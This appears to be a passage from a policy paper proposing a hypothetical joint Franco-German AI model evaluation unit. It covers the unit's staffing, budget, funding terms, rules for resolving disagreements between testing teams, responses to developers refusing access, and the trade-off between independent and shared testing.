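In a joint test programme, the two states would write and own a set of tests together over perhaps three years. Each would keep a full copy, so neither would lose much if the partnership broke up. But once test questions appear in a model's training data, the model's score rises without any gain in ability, a problem that Bucknall and colleagues mention among the reasons for joint work on reliability. The programme would have to keep replacing its questions, so the partners would soon want permanent staff.

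The binational research institute meets the most conditions but takes the longest to build. ISL opened 15 months after the governments signed its agreement, even though it already had a site and a team. A new AI institute would have neither, and it would compete with INESIA and DE-AISI for the same few specialists. This design best suits work that does not depend on the latest models, such as research on how to measure a test's reliability.

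An inspection agency suits the United States and China far better than France and Germany, because neither the French nor the German government fears the other country's AI developers. But the United States and China lack the methods to run one. Bucknall and colleagues describe techniques for verifying the use of computing power as still at an early stage. Argentina and Brazil built up to ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, in stages, and an agreed definition of an AI incident would be a comparable first step for the United States and China.

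### A Franco-German evaluation unit

For France and Germany, the most promising design is a joint test programme with a small permanent staff. The unit described here is hypothetical, and most of its figures are assumptions chosen to check whether its parts are compatible.

A short treaty gives the unit legal personality, so it can sign confidentiality agreements with developers, which INESIA and DE-AISI cannot do. Like them, it has no power to regulate. Pralle and colleagues report that some German proposals would have DE-AISI give the whole federal government regular situation assessments. The unit would supply the measurements for these assessments, and each national institute would write its own.

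The unit has 40 posts:

| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Director and deputy | 2 |
| Hacking tests | 10 |
| Biology and chemistry tests | 6 |
| Tests for loss of control | 6 |
| Test software and secure computing | 8 |
| Statistics and checking | 4 |
| Access agreements, law and security | 4 |

Bitkom's figures for the British institute imply a total cost of €300,000 per employee per year. At that rate, 40 posts would cost €12 million a year. Outside specialists and extra computing would add €2 million, so each state would pay €7 million a year, about 9% of what Bitkom wants for DE-AISI alone in a normal year.

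The 22 testers could complete eight full examinations and 20 light rounds a year in about two-thirds of their time, leaving the rest for new tests. If each works 44 weeks a year, they supply 968 working weeks. A full examination takes 12 people five weeks, or 60 working weeks, and a light round takes four people two weeks, or eight working weeks. The full examinations and light rounds together use 640 working weeks.

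In this example, Germany hosts the unit and France nominates the director, who makes the final decisions on methods. Seconded staff can start before the treaty takes effect, but the director must set their tasks and appraise their work, or the director will be in the same position as Dassault on the fighter. The unit pays staff on its own scale, as the procurement agency OCCAR does. Both national institutes keep up-to-date copies of every test and result, so the host would gain little from a break-up.

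Funding lasts five years, perhaps from January 2028 to December 2032. The governments must decide on renewal by the end of 2030, and if they do not, the last two years of funding pay for an orderly closure. If neither country votes early, that deadline falls after the German election of 2029 and before the French presidential election of 2032. A government that wants to leave sooner must give two years' notice and keep paying during that time.

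### When the partners disagree about a finding

For any serious finding, two teams in the unit, one with a French lead and one with a German lead, test the model separately using different problems. A German scientist oversees the whole test of a French company's model, and vice versa.

Suppose the French-led team sees the model solve 23 of 50 hacking problems, or 46%, and the German-led team sees it solve 18 of 50, or 36%. The average is 41%, and the standard error of the difference is roughly

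√(2 × 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points. The two results are one standard error apart, which chance explains easily. The rule could treat any gap below two standard errors, here 20 points, as agreement and report both scores with the average. To tell a real ten-point gap from chance, each team would need about 200 problems.

If the gap is larger, the teams swap problems and test again within five working days. If they still read the result differently, the report includes both opinions and names the scientists who hold them. Both governments receive the measurements at the same time, and neither can change them. The unit never declares a model safe or unsafe, so the governments don't need to agree on a single verdict, and each decides for itself what to do. The drawback is that a developer could quote whichever opinion is milder.

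Software flaws that one government might want to keep secret need a separate rule, under which the unit would warn the software's maker within seven days unless both governments agreed to wait. Neither state could then block a warning alone or be surprised by one. An intelligence service might respond by withholding its best methods from the unit, and the partners would have to accept that loss.

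### When a developer or its government refuses access

If a developer refuses early access, the unit tests the model on the day it goes on sale and states publicly that it had no earlier access. It may also tell the EU's AI Office, but it must not pass on anything a developer lent it voluntarily.

A harder case arises if a developer, or Washington, offers model access to only one of the two states. Banning that state from accepting would leave both without the model. The treaty should let a state accept alone if it tells its partner within a day, asks for the same access for the partner, and shares whatever conclusions the contract permits. Staff who see the model under such a contract should stay out of the joint work on it.

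If Washington refuses both, most of the light rounds can still go ahead after launch. The eight full examinations would suffer more because they need a version of the model without the usual refusals. Testers could spend that time instead on models with downloadable weights, which they can run and modify themselves. If the unit went 18 months without early access to any leading model, the director would have to report this publicly, and ministers would have to narrow the unit's task or close the unit.

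### Where testing differs from building weapons

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from weapons programmes, which differ from an evaluation unit in several ways. An evaluation unit exports nothing and gives factories almost no work, so France and Germany would have little reason to repeat their worst quarrels. But weapons programmes have firms and unions to defend them at budget time, and an evaluation unit has hardly any. A dramatic collapse is therefore less likely than in a weapons programme, but slow neglect may not be.

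AI also moves faster than military procurement. Armies argue for years over a tank that will serve for decades, but a new AI model may be out of date within months. A treaty that listed specific tests would be obsolete before both parliaments had ratified it. The treaty can instead name the dangers to test for and let the director choose the tests, much as ILL keeps one reactor and changes the instruments around it. Because models change so quickly, a government that takes three weeks to approve a report has in effect blocked it, so the rules should settle as much as possible in advance.

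A third difference is that France and Germany owned or regulated the firms that built their weapons, but the most capable models belong mostly to American companies. This weakens the comparison with ABACC, whose two members can open their own plants to inspectors. Symphonie is a closer but discouraging precedent. Dependence on foreign firms does have one advantage for the partnership, because most bad findings would concern neither partner's industry and the two governments would seldom have to accuse each other.

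The most serious objection to a joint unit is that two independent tests may be worth more than one. If each institute misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A single joint test would miss it 20% of the time. Two tests also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a danger in 5% of cases, at least one does so in almost 10%.

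Testers' mistakes overlap because they read the same research and use similar software. If INESIA and DE-AISI each missed a danger 20% of the time, and half of each institute's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss it about 11% of the time. That is still much better than the 20% for a single team, so merging the two institutes would save money but make safety testing less reliable.

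The two-team rule recovers part of the benefit inside the unit. The partners could keep more of that benefit by sharing only what is expensive or tedious to duplicate, such as secure computers, test software and studies with human volunteers, while each national institute keeps a private set of problems. Shared software can still give both institutes the same wrong answer, so they should repeat a few of the unit's tests each year with their own tools.
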